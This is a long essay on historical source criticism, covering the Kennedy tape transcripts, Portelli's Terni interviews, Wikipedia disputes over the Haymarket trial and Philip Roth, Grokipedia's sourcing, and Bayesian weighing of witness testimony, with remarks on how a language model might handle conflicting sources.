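Ranke's test of internal consistency reveals a small error. Kennedy writes that the president met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, "late Wednesday afternoon," which would be October 17. A photo caption in the same book dates the meeting to Thursday, October 18. The caption is right, because the president spent Wednesday campaigning in New England. This is the sort of trivial mistake that memory research would lead us to expect, and it is no reason to distrust the rest of the account.

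The president's secret tapes provide a better check on the larger claims. According to the Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings*, a Secret Service agent hid microphones in the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office in the summer of 1962, and the president worked them by a switch at his place at the table. Robert Kennedy had charge of the tapes after the president's assassination, family aides periodically removed many of them between 1965 and 1973, and at least four are missing. This gap is less serious than it would normally be, because the memoir in question is Robert Kennedy's own, and anyone doctoring the tapes on his behalf would have started with the passages that embarrass him, which are still there.

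Historians also disagree about whether Robert Kennedy knew of the microphones in October 1962. This matters because people who know they are being recorded may tailor what they say to future listeners. But if Kennedy had done that, he would presumably have sounded more like he does in the memoir.

He sounded different on October 16, the first day of the crisis. In *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sheldon Stern quotes him warning that air strikes would "kill an awful lot a people." He was arguing that only a full invasion would justify so many deaths, though out of context the line could pass for a moral objection. That evening he rejected the blockade ("We're gonna have to sink Russian ships") and suggested staging an incident to justify an invasion, such as "sink the *Maine* again or something!" The *Maine* was an American battleship whose explosion in Havana harbor helped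 start a war with Spain in 1898. On October 25 he wanted to reconsider bombing. Stern, who was the Kennedy Library's historian for more than twenty years, calls him "a hawk from the start," and this evidence supports that description.

In the memoir, he also passes the president a note during the first day's talk of an air strike: "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." The tape recorded only sound, so historians can't use it to check whether he wrote the note.

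Two of Stern's other claims are weaker. Kennedy wrote that the group spent more time on the moral question than on any other matter in the first five days, and Stern calls this "absolutely false" based on the tapes. But several of the sessions Kennedy describes took place at the State Department, where the president could not tape them. In his notes from one of these sessions, on October 19, the State Department lawyer Leonard Meeker recorded Kennedy objecting that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions. Stern accepts that Kennedy took this stand, but treats it as an exception to his usual views. The tapes show that the moral question did not dominate the White House meetings, but not how much time the group spent on it elsewhere.

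The other claim is that the president stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. Stern, answering the biographer Robert Caro, replies that the president missed White House meetings only when he was out of town. Caro had repeated just one of the reasons in Robert Kennedy's memoir, and reading the memoir itself resolves much of the contradiction. Robert Kennedy also says that the president did not want to arouse attention, which agrees with Stern's own explanation of the campaign trips. He describes the group working at the State Department on the Thursday, when the president was in Washington.

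### Who wrote the transcript?

Most people who quote the tapes have read transcripts rather than listened to the recordings, because helicopters, rattling cups and air conditioning drown out some of the speakers. A transcript is a new document with its own author, as Stern and Max Holland pointed out in 2005 in a passage reprinted in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. The official transcript of the first meeting, *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), has a printed warning to check all quotations against the audio before publishing them.

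Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts of all the declassified crisis tapes in 1997, working from drafts by court reporters. In a 2000 review of *The Kennedy Tapes*, Stern compared their text for October 18 with the whole tape and spot-checked the other days. The last row of the table comes from his later History News Network article, *Errors Still Afflict the Transcripts of the Kennedy Presidential Recordings*.

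| Speaker | Printed in 1997 | What Stern hears |
|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy, October 18, on nuclear war | "the prime failure" | "the final failure" |
| General Taylor, October 18, on anti-aircraft missile sites | "have become operational" | "would soon become operational" |
| Robert Kennedy, October 18, on the blockade | "the invasion of Russian ships" | "the examination of Russian ships" |
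| President Kennedy, October 27, on what the Soviets want | "some compensation on Cuba" | "some conversation on Cuba" |
| McNamara, October 27 | "if we call off these air strikes" | "if we call up these air squadrons" |

McNamara's line shows how a historian spots a corrupt text. The printed version has him suggesting that air strikes be canceled that night, but none were scheduled, and canceling them would not have looked firm when he was urging the president to keep up the pressure. Calling up reserve squadrons fits his argument. Plausibility alone is an unreliable guide (it misled Lord Mersey about the Titanic), but in this case anyone can check the recording.

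The editors replied that Stern had found only 17 errors in more than 200,000 words, none of them very important. A later History News Network article counted 22 in the same review. Both counts are minimums, since Stern had checked only one day in full. May and Zelikow later conceded that using court reporters had been a mistake. Stern judged the next edition, in 2001, much more accurate, but he still listed about 100 significant errors in it, including the one about McNamara's air strikes.

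Stern makes mistakes too. He had insisted that the general who complained on October 19 of being "screwed" was Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. The editors said it was David Shoup of the Marines, and Stern agreed after listening again. In the memoir, Shoup tells the president at the same meeting that he is "in a pretty bad fix," but Stern hears LeMay say this on the tape. Stern is probably right, but he has confused these two voices before. The memoir also gives the president's reply almost word for word. Robert Kennedy had ordered transcripts of the tapes soon after his brother's death, so he may have taken the exchange from one of them. If so, the book and the tape are not independent accounts of it.

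Transcribing a tape is easier for someone who knows the voices. In 1985 McGeorge Bundy, who had been the president's national security adviser, listened to tapes of meetings he had attended, and Bundy and Blight published his transcripts in *October 27, 1962*. But he was transcribing his own part in the crisis, so a careful reader would want someone else to have heard the tape too.

A language model usually receives only the clean text of a transcript, without this background. If a search tool returns "if we call off these air strikes" from the 2001 edition, the quotation comes from respected scholars, and nothing in the text shows that anyone disputes the wording. Corrections are also slow to reach readers. Stern found that a fourth printing of the 1997 book had quietly fixed three errors, while the uncorrected copies stayed in circulation. A model quoting a recording should name the edition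 of the transcript and treat a single surprising word as unconfirmed until someone has checked the audio.

### Self-serving and missing records

Officials have long written records with an eye to how they will look. Langlois and Seignobos observed that minutes often misstate the hour of a meeting or who was present, to make it appear that the meeting had the quorum or date the rules required. A signature on the minutes proves that the signer accepted them, but not that he attended.

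McNamara's account of the Cuban missile crisis changed within a year. In the fall of 1963 he reminded President Kennedy of the instructions "you and I were giving" to limit action against Soviet ships, but Stern shows that during the crisis he had backed Robert Kennedy's proposal to seize a ship even if it had turned back. The president's secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, said the recorders existed because advisers had reversed themselves in a similar way, claiming in public to have opposed the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba after favoring it in private. May and Zelikow think it more likely that the president wanted material for his memoirs. Either way, he decided what to record, and the Miller Center notes pauses on the early tapes when he was discussing how to handle legislative leaders.

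Other events are never written down, or the records are lost. The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts for a narrative, and when they decide afterward which facts were important. One of his cases is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution who kept fighting the French after Henry Christophe, a rival commander, had gone over to them. Christophe later had him killed, became king, and built a palace called Sans-Souci near the place where the colonel died. The colonel left very little behind compared with Christophe's letters, portraits and buildings, and many writers have traced the palace's name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam instead.

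When a model finds no record of something, it has to account for whether anyone present would have written it down and whether anyone later had a reason to keep the record. It can learn almost nothing about a man from ten thousand pages about a palace if none of them mention him. Such pages far outnumber pages about him in training text, so the model can easily mistake a missing record for evidence that something didn't happen.

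### The wrong date for a death in Terni

Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker, died on March 17, 1949, in Terni, a factory town in central Italy. Police had clashed with workers leaving the plant to protest against Italy joining NATO. When the oral historian Alessandro Portelli interviewed townspeople decades later, many of them said he had died in October 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks.

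By the tests described so far, the documents are more reliable than the interviews. Portelli did not dispute the documented date, but he asked why so many people had made the same mistake, and concluded that it met a need. The workers had not been able to respond to the killing in 1949, and the memory was humiliating. In 1953 they had fought back for days. Moving the death to 1953 connected it to the loss of their jobs, a cause that still mattered to them, and to a response they could be proud of. For Portelli, errors like this are a large part of why oral sources are valuable, because they show what an event meant to the people who lived through it.

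His explanation is open to some doubt. The townspeople had been talking to one another for decades, so the same wrong date in a hundred interviews might come from a few early storytellers. People also merge similar events without any deeper motive, and two clashes with the police in one town are easy to merge. But ordinary confusion does not explain very well why people came to connect the death with the layoffs instead of NATO. John Dean's account of his September meeting with Nixon was similarly skewed toward what Dean felt should have happened.

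Like the British report on the Titanic, the interviews are poor evidence for one question, when Trastulli died, but good evidence for another, what the layoffs meant to Terni. A model asked for the date should answer 1949, without choosing a year between the conflicting ones or calling the date disputed. If asked what the layoffs meant, it should mention that the interviews misdate the death, and explain that their date is wrong.

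### Do historians agree on what counts as proof?

David Hackett Fischer complained in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) that historians do not agree on specific rules of proof or widely follow the ones they have. If he is right, there may be no settled method for a model to learn.

A good deal of evidence supports him. Langlois and Seignobos held that a historian should never assert a fact on one person's word, only report that the person had stated it. Historians of the ancient world constantly break this rule because a single author is often their only source. Historians disagree even more about oral tradition. Langlois and Seignobos wanted to reject legend outright as evidence for events. Gilbert Garraghan, an American Jesuit who wrote a guide to historical method in 1946, would accept an oral tradition under certain conditions for up to about 150 years. The last of the seven rules is that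 when two sources conflict and nothing else can decide between them, the historian should prefer the one that fits common sense, which is close to what Mersey did.

In these disputes, though, historians disagree mostly about how much evidence is enough, and much less about what to ask. They all think it matters who wrote a document, and none of them accepts a claim from an author who had no way of knowing. Stern and the transcript editors quarreled for years, but they agreed on what would settle each point, and each side conceded some points after listening again. This shared standard made it possible to set up a procedure for reviewing corrections. Timothy Naftali, who worked on the 2001 edition, promised in a reply on History News Network that at least two scholars would review each of Stern's corrections before the volume editors decided.

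In 1984 the philosopher C. Behan McCullagh tried to set a threshold for accepting a historical explanation. He argued that a historian may accept one if it accounts for more of the evidence than its rivals do, makes that evidence more probable, needs fewer new assumptions, and leads by so much that further research is unlikely to overturn it. The test is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large the lead must be, so two careful historians could still apply it differently. People who write training examples for a model therefore have reason to label the answers to the separate questions (who wrote the document, when, and what they could see) apart from the final verdict. Experts will mostly agree on those answers, but where they disagree on the verdict, a single "correct" label would teach the model to be more confident than the experts are.

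## How encyclopedias settle disputes and pass on errors

Historians can leave a question open for decades, but an encyclopedia has to print something in the meantime. Volunteers write Wikipedia, mostly under pseudonyms, and nobody can easily check their expertise. The site's rules therefore steer them toward judging publications rather than evidence about the past.

### What Wikipedia's editors may and may not do

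Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, lets editors add a statement only if a reliable source has already published it, even if they are sure it is true. An earlier version used the phrase "verifiability, not truth" for this rule. For history, academic and peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest, but textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers also count. Unpublished material does not count, so an editor could not cite the great-grandmother's letter about the Titanic while it sat in a family drawer. The letter would count as published once it was in an archive open to the public.

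Wikipedia's no original research policy, in a copy from the same month, bars editors from writing "A and B, therefore C" when one source supports A and another supports B, unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the topic. This ban on "synthesis" also covers implied conclusions. An editor can't write that the United Nations aims to keep the peace "but" there have been 160 wars since its creation, because the "but" implies a failure that neither source mentions. Bill Wormstedt's sorting of the Titanic survivors would have been original research if he had done it in a Wikipedia article.

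The same policy restricts primary sources, which for Wikipedia include diaries, witness statements and trial records. Editors may use them for plain descriptions that any educated reader could check, but they need a secondary source for any interpretation.

When reliable sources disagree, Wikipedia's editors must give each view "due weight," meaning space roughly proportional to its prominence in those sources. Jimmy Wales, one of its founders, wrote that the view of an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in a side article, regardless of whether it is true or anyone can prove it. The policy did not always call for proportional space. Larry Sanger, the other founder, quotes his own January 2002 draft of the neutrality policy, which said an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct."

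Someone who asks a language model what happened usually wants a conclusion drawn from all the sources together, even if no single source states it. Wikipedia's editors aren't allowed to write such conclusions. A model can learn a lot from how Wikipedia describes a dispute, but if it copies the method, it will report what most published authors think happened instead of answering the user's question.

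### Timothy Messer-Kruse and the Haymarket trial

On May 4, 1886, someone threw a bomb at police officers who were breaking up a labor rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago. The explosion and the gunfire after it killed seven officers and at least four civilians. A jury convicted eight anarchists as conspirators, although prosecutors did not claim that any of them had thrown the bomb. The state hanged four. Most historians have since regarded the trial as a miscarriage of justice.

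Timothy Messer-Kruse, a labor historian at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, checked the trial transcript and concluded that Wikipedia's article was wrong to state that the prosecution had offered "no evidence" connecting any of the defendants with the bombing. The jury had heard 118 people testify. Messer-Kruse told WNYC Studios that prosecutors had introduced some of the first chemical forensic evidence in an American trial, and that witnesses had described helping one of the defendants assemble bombs on the day of the attack.

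Messer-Kruse deleted the line in 2009 and explained why in the editing log, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012). Another editor reversed the change within minutes and asked for reliable sources. Messer-Kruse cited the testimony, which the Library of Congress had put online, and a peer-reviewed article he had written. In a later essay about the dispute, quoted in The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012), he recalled an editor scolding him for deleting "information supported by the majority of sources." Editors also told him that the transcript and the coroners' records were invalid because they were primary sources.

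He tried again two years later, after he had published a book on the trial with an academic press. This edit lasted five minutes. Skomorokh (2012), in *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprints the reply as Messer-Kruse gave it. If all historians but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, the editor explained, Wikipedia would have to report that most historians say green and one says blue. "We're not in the business of weighing claims," the editor added. (The example has already changed in retelling. In Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?*, there are 99 historians and the year is 1880.)

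Messer-Kruse's essay appeared in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* on February 12, 2012, and newspapers and radio programs picked it up. By the end of the month, editors had removed the "no evidence" line, and other volunteers were working through the rest of his suggestions. The article now presents the trial's unfairness as the prevailing view and sets out the case against it, attributed to Messer-Kruse. It also gives two views of how the police officers died. Paul Avrich, who wrote a well-known history of the affair in 1984, thought police bullets had killed most of them, while Messer-Kruse thinks armed protesters probably shot several.

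Most of this story comes from Messer-Kruse, but other people could check it because Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every edit. In a comment under Skomorokh's article, an editor called Uncle G reported having trouble matching the professor's account with the edit history. Another commenter counted only about a dozen edits by Messer-Kruse in 2009 and another dozen in 2011, and thought he had given up too easily. A third agreed with the editors that one of his sources, a blog, was unacceptable, but thought they might have taken the "undue weight" argument too far. None of the three disputed that editors had rejected his changes.

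The editors were arguably stricter than their own rules. Applied to the Haymarket transcript, the 2024 wording of the policy would work out roughly like this:

| Statement | Can it rest on the transcript alone? |
|---|---|
| A witness testified to helping a defendant make bombs on the day of the bombing | Yes, because any reader can check it |
| The witness was telling the truth | No, because this interprets the testimony |
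| Two witnesses' testimony, taken together, identifies the bomber | No, because this is synthesis |
| The trial was fair by the standards of 1886 | No, but an editor can attribute it to a historian who has published it |

"The prosecution presented no evidence" is false if the statement in the first row is true. It may be a simplified version of a more careful claim. When Governor John Peter Altgeld pardoned the three surviving defendants in 1893, he wrote that the evidence showed no connection between the defendants and whoever threw the bomb. That could be right even if prosecutors presented a lot of evidence about something else.

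### Philip Roth and the origin of his novel

Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain* (2000) is about Coleman Silk, a classics professor who loses his career after he asks whether two absent students are "spooks." Silk means ghosts, but the students turn out to be Black, and other people take the word as a slur. Silk is himself a Black man who has spent his adult life passing as white. He reminded some reviewers of Anatole Broyard, a literary critic who had hidden his Black ancestry. In 2012 Roth found that Wikipedia's article on the novel described it as "allegedly inspired" by Broyard's life.

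Roth asked Wikipedia, through an intermediary, to remove this claim. In *An Open Letter to Wikipedia*, he quotes the reply that an administrator sent on August 25. The administrator accepted that an author is the greatest authority on their own work, but said that Wikipedia needed secondary sources. Roth summarized this as being told he "was not a credible source." The World (2016) then quoted Roth's summary as the administrator's own words, which made a fairly polite refusal sound insulting.

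*The New Yorker* published the letter on its website on September 7. Roth wrote that the book came from something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist at Princeton. Longreads (2012) reprints the passage in which Tumin, taking the roll one day in the fall of 1985, asks his class about two students he has never met: "Do they exist or are they spooks?" Silk asks the same question in the novel. Editors amended the Wikipedia article soon after the letter came out. Later versions report both the comparison with Broyard and Roth's denial.

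Some Wikipedians thought the article had needed no correction. The Longest Now's *Open Letterer* (2012) quotes one who argued that the section was about the novel's reception and neutrally reported the opinion of Michiko Kakutani, a *New York Times* critic. That would justify saying that a critic saw a resemblance to Broyard, but not the phrase Roth objected to, which was about where the book came from. GBH (2012) quotes Roth acknowledging that editors had already changed the precise wording by the time he wrote, so the two sides may partly have been arguing about different versions.

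Roth's account also makes two separate claims, that Silk's downfall was based on Tumin and that Broyard contributed nothing. The wording of the question ties the downfall closely to Tumin, and Tumin's colleagues could in principle have confirmed what happened to him. But Tumin was not passing as white, so the incident doesn't explain the part of the story that reminded people of Broyard. The only evidence for the second claim is Roth's word, given twelve years after the book came out, though it is still the best evidence anyone has about what was in his mind. A model could reasonably answer that Roth based the classroom incident on Tumin and denied using Broyard, and that several critics had suspected otherwise.

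Wikipedia would not take Roth's word in August but accepted it in September because a magazine had printed his letter. The letter added no independent evidence, but it established who was speaking, which is the first thing historians check about any document. Before that, the editors had only a message from someone who said they represented him. Under the 2024 wording, a statement on Roth's own website might also have been enough to support "Roth says," provided nobody had reason to doubt it was his.

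### When the majority deserves its weight

There is a good argument for Wikipedia's rules. A person with one document may have misread it, or may not know about the letter in another archive that explains it. A historian who has read the whole archive has had the chance to catch such mistakes, and reviewers and rivals have had the chance to object. An editor with no training can't repeat that work, but can usually find out whether it was done. The rules also protect the encyclopedia from people who invent history. The rule that turned Messer-Kruse away also turns away many cranks, who can look like him to an outsider because they too bring documents and insist that the experts are wrong.

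Messer-Kruse's account was also disputed. Feurer (2012), a fellow labor historian, objects in the post *Haymarket on Trial* that Messer-Kruse portrayed the anarchists as part of a terrorist network by relying on a book by Michael Schaack, the police captain who led the investigation. Schaack wrote of anarchist women as "squaws" doing "war dances." A reader replying to Feurer added that Schaack's own superintendent had called the whole book a fabrication. Feurer considers all the evidence at the trial tainted and open to debate. The transcript can't resolve that objection, because it proves only what the witnesses said. An encyclopedia that had replaced the standard account with Messer-Kruse's in 2009 would have fixed one false sentence but adopted a reading of the trial that other specialists had not yet had time to examine.

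Feurer also disputes Messer-Kruse's claim that earlier historians ignored the possibility that the anarchist Rudolph Schnaubelt threw the bomb. Feurer found ten mentions of Schnaubelt in one earlier collection alone. A review in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Trial of the Haymarket Anarchists* similarly points out that Messer-Kruse criticized James Green for playing down the importance of violence to the anarchists, though Green had called two of the defendants "ultra-militants."

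One drawback of the rules is that they delay corrections. A statement that anyone could have checked against the transcript stayed in the article for more than two years after Messer-Kruse first tried to remove it. Roth waited about two weeks for a correction. Both corrections came after a well-known publication published the complainant's account, an opportunity that most people who find an error about their family or town will never have.

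The larger problem is that editors can follow the rules and still reproduce the majority's mistake, as they might have done with the Titanic if Wikipedia had existed before 1985. Due weight also depends on how prominent a view is in publications, not on how many people have investigated the matter. According to a profile of Messer-Kruse posted by Hawaii Free Press, earlier researchers had not used the Haymarket transcript at all and had relied on an abstract prepared by the defense lawyers. If so, many histories that agree about what the prosecution presented might be little stronger as evidence than the abstract alone. Feurer's objections are a reason to check the footnotes of those histories before accepting the profile's claim.

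A model shouldn't discard the majority view, but it should look at what the majority relied on. Dozens of specialists have considered whether the Haymarket trial was fair, and their broad agreement is good evidence. But if the question is whether prosecutors called witnesses who described making bombs, one page of the trial transcript is better evidence than the specialists' agreement.

### Circular sourcing

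Wikipedia's rules assume that a published source got its facts from somewhere other than Wikipedia. Circular sourcing happens when that assumption fails. Someone adds an error to an encyclopedia, a journalist copies it without saying where it came from, and an editor then cites the article as proof, which makes the error look better supported than many true statements.

In February 2009, a false name spread from German Wikipedia to the national press in about two days. On the evening of February 8, as news broke that Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg would become economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in his article. Spiegel Online and other news outlets copied the list, and on February 10 the tabloid *Bild* printed it on its front page. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the extra name, one of them cited Spiegel Online in support of it. The prankster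 then described the hoax on BILDblog, a website that monitors the German press. Because of one edit, a careful reader could for a short time have found "Wilhelm" in an encyclopedia, a respected news site and the country's best-selling newspaper.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia, but journalists rarely admit to using it. Editors can partly check for this in an article's edit history. If a claim was in the article before its cited source came out, the source may have copied it, although both might have drawn on something older. Most other websites don't keep a public history, so finding copies there means comparing the texts.

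Scholars can create the same problem without an encyclopedia. The policy cites a 2014 article on "academic urban legends" by the Norwegian anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal. He traced the popular story that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, and found that academics had passed it on by citing one another instead of looking for the original error.

### Grokipedia

On October 27, 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, as an alternative to Wikipedia. It opened with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full-scale comparison of the two. Many entries carry the Creative Commons license under which Wikipedia lets people reuse its text, and these were on average 90% similar to the corresponding Wikipedia articles. When such an entry agrees with Wikipedia, the agreement usually does nothing to confirm the claim.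 An error copied from Wikipedia could also remain in Grokipedia after Wikipedia's editors had fixed the original.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia also draw on many of the same websites, and 57 domains are among the 100 most cited in both. But *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia used a lower share of sources rated reliable by Wikipedia's editors and in an outside set of ratings, and a higher share of sources rated unreliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the English Wikipedia cited neither. These numbers are tiny for a site of that size, and they are better evidence of how little screening there was than of what a typical entry is like.

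Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia is more scholarly than Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources, as well as on government and user-generated ones. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that it relied less on academic sources, both in 1,000 pairs of articles on Wikipedia's most-revised topics and in 200 pairs on core topics that the researchers collected in September 2026.

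| | Most-revised topics | Core topics |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of articles | 1,000 | 200 |
| Pairs in which Grokipedia's academic share is lower | 69% | 88% |
| Citations per 1,000 words | Fewer in Grokipedia | Fewer in Grokipedia |

The choice of articles probably explains part of the disagreement. Wikipedia's volunteers have spent years finding scholarly references for heavily edited and important topics, while a full-scale comparison also includes hundreds of thousands of obscure ones. The two studies may also have categorized sources differently. The second study is the better guide to articles about well-known historical events, because the articles it covers are more like them.

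The studies also seem to conflict about the number of citations, but differences in article length can explain this. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's articles cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia's but were also much longer. An article with twice the citations and three times the words has fewer citations per 1,000 words, so a long reference list in a Grokipedia entry doesn't show that its individual statements are better supported.

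In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. Journalists chose the questions, so the test can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The citations appeared more often in answers about obscure subjects, where readers are least likely to notice a mistake, than in answers about the notorious falsehoods the reporters tried. One answer repeated false details about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness in the libel suit that the Holocaust denier David Irving brought and lost. The judge's long ruling is public, and Evans wrote a book about the case.

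## How much each account should change the answer

A language model asked whether the Titanic broke in two has to turn conflicting accounts into a degree of confidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each account should change that confidence.

### From prior odds to an answer

Let H be the claim that the ship broke apart and E be one witness's report that it did. P(H) is the prior probability, meaning how likely the claim was before the report. P(H | E), the "probability of H given E," is the posterior probability, meaning how likely the claim is afterward. Bayes' rule relates them:

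P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

The rule also holds for not-H, the claim that the ship stayed whole:

P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) ÷ P(E)

P(E), the overall chance of getting such a report, is awkward to estimate, but it disappears when we divide the first equation by the second:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not-H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability of the claim is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

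Suppose, using made-up figures, that the odds of a sinking liner breaking up at the surface are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance, before anyone hears from a witness. A typical witness reports a break 70% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 3.5. One report brings the odds to 3.5 to 9, or about 28%. To check this, imagine 100 such sinkings. Ten ships break, and the witness reports seven of those breaks. The other ninety stay whole, but the witness reports a break in 18 of them. Seven of the 25 reports are true, which is 28%.

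If several witnesses are independent, we can multiply their ratios. Witnesses are independent here if, once we know whether the ship broke, we learn nothing more about what one will say by hearing another.

| Evidence for a break | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 9 | 10% |
| One witness | 3.5 ÷ 9 | 28% |
| Two independent witnesses | 3.5² ÷ 9 | 58% |
| Three independent witnesses | 3.5³ ÷ 9 | 83% |
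| Three people repeating one witness | 3.5 × 1 × 1 ÷ 9 | 28% |

In the last row, one witness reported a break and the other accounts only repeat that report. Their content would be the same whether or not the witness was right, so each has a ratio of 1.

People can give an additional account too little weight or too much. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch found in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* that people consistently underestimate how much a corroborating report adds. In two experiments, Xie and Hayes asked people to judge which of two urns several informants were describing. Whether the informants had relied on one another generally made little difference to people's judgments. A model that learned from human judgments could learn both errors.

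The prior matters as much as the testimony. If Lord Mersey, who led the British inquiry, had started with a prior of zero, no number of witnesses could have changed his mind, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

Intelligence analysts who use the Admiralty Code grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. In the essay *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker treats reliability as roughly the likelihood and credibility as the prior, and complains that the code never combines the two grades. He blames some intelligence failures on trusting a good source about something implausible, such as Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories, and others on giving too much weight to the prior, as when Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's attack in 1973.

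### How motive, delay and opportunity change the rates

The calculation can include every test that psychologists and historians apply to an account by using two rates: how often such a witness would report the event if it happened, and how often they would report it if it did not. The figures in this table are again only illustrative, and each row starts from the 10% prior.

| Witness who reports a break | Rate if it happened | Rate if it did not | Ratio | Probability afterward |
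|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical witness | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 28% |
| Had a poor view and was partly guessing | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
| Spoke years later, after reading other accounts | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Stood to gain if people believed it | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Stood to lose if people believed it | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

A poor view brings the two rates closer together, because the report depends less on what happened. Delay can do the same, especially if the witness has had time to absorb other people's stories. A motive to claim a break mostly raises the rate of false reports.

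The last row shows why testimony against the speaker's own interest can count for more. An officer who feared for his career would be less willing to report a break, whether or not one happened, but he would have little reason to invent one. The ratio rises only because the second rate falls proportionally further than the first. If the officer's rates were 40% and 15%, the ratio would be 2.7, and his report would count for less than a typical witness's.

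The same motive makes the officer's denial weaker evidence. Suppose every witness says either that the ship broke or that it didn't. The officer then denies a break 60% of the time if it happened and 95% of the time if it did not, a ratio of 0.63. A typical witness's denial has a ratio of 0.375, so it is stronger evidence against a break. If Bill Wormstedt is right that the Titanic's officers feared for their careers, Charles Lightoller's confident "utterly untrue" should have moved Mersey less than the same words from a passenger.

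A false report can be a mistake or a lie, and the philosopher John Earman treats the two separately in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). If *m* is the chance that a witness mistakes an intact ship for a broken one, *d* is the chance that they lie about what they saw, and the two are independent, the rate of false reports is *m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*d*. A 15% chance of a mistake and a 7% chance of a lie would give about the 20% in the example. Evidence that the witness is honest reduces only *d*, so a perfectly honest witness would still report an intact ship as broken 15% of the time.

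Each retelling weakens an account further, as when a family passes down the story of what a great-grandmother saw from a lifeboat. In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker multiplies the reliability of each link, so if one person preserves 50% of the original information and the next passes on 90% of what they heard, 45% of the original remains. That 45% is not the probability that the story is true. If a coin flip decided what the listener heard whenever the original was lost, the typical witness's rates of 70% and 20% would become 59% and 36.5%, and their ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.6.

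Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, says historians prefer diaries and bureaucratic reports to memoirs because diaries and reports are written before memory has had as much time to distort events, and by people with no motive to deceive. The point about time is sound, but the one about motive is too generous to bureaucrats, who sometimes write minutes to protect themselves.

### When a record says nothing

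An account's silence about an event is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of silence if the event happened divided by the chance of silence if it did not. Suppose the keeper of a ship's log would record a collision 95% of the time and would never invent one. A log that mentions no collision then has a ratio of 0.05, which lowers a 50% probability to about 5%. If the keeper would record a minor scrape only 10% of the time, a log that mentions no scrape has a ratio of 0.9, which lowers a 50% probability only to about 47%.

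For old documents, somebody also has to have kept the record and somebody has to have found it. If writing, keeping and finding each had a 50% chance, a mention would reach the historian only one time in eight. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.875, which is close to no evidence. This makes it hard to infer anything from the scarcity of documents about Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, the Haitian colonel whose rival became king.

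Witnesses can be treated the same way. Earman gives the example of a religious enthusiast who was well placed to see a miracle and would have told everyone about it. If that person never mentioned the miracle, their silence would be strong evidence that they didn't see one. But if nobody asked a Titanic survivor whether the ship broke apart, the survivor's silence is hardly any evidence that it stayed intact.

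### Hume, miracles and independent witnesses

Philosophers have long debated how much testimony can prove, usually with miracles as the example. In 1748 David Hume wrote that no testimony could establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one reading of this using Bayes' rule, though scholars still dispute whether Hume meant it. If H is the claim that the miracle happened and E is the testimony for it, P(not-H) and P(E | H) are both close to 1, so the posterior odds are roughly P(H) ÷ P(E | not-H). The miracle is then more likely than not only if its prior probability is higher than the probability of getting this testimony if no miracle had happened.

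Earman thinks the maxim, read as a claim about probability, is close to a tautology. Everyone in the eighteenth-century debate agreed that a miracle needed very strong evidence, but they disputed whether testimony could ever be strong enough. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, argued in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses could always establish a miracle if they told the truth more often than not.

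Earman shows that an even weaker condition is enough. Witnesses only have to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Someone who reports a break 90% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there wasn't is a poor witness, but their report still has a ratio of 1.5. With the 70% and 20% rates used earlier, 37 independent witnesses would make an event with a prior of one in 10²⁰ more likely than not.

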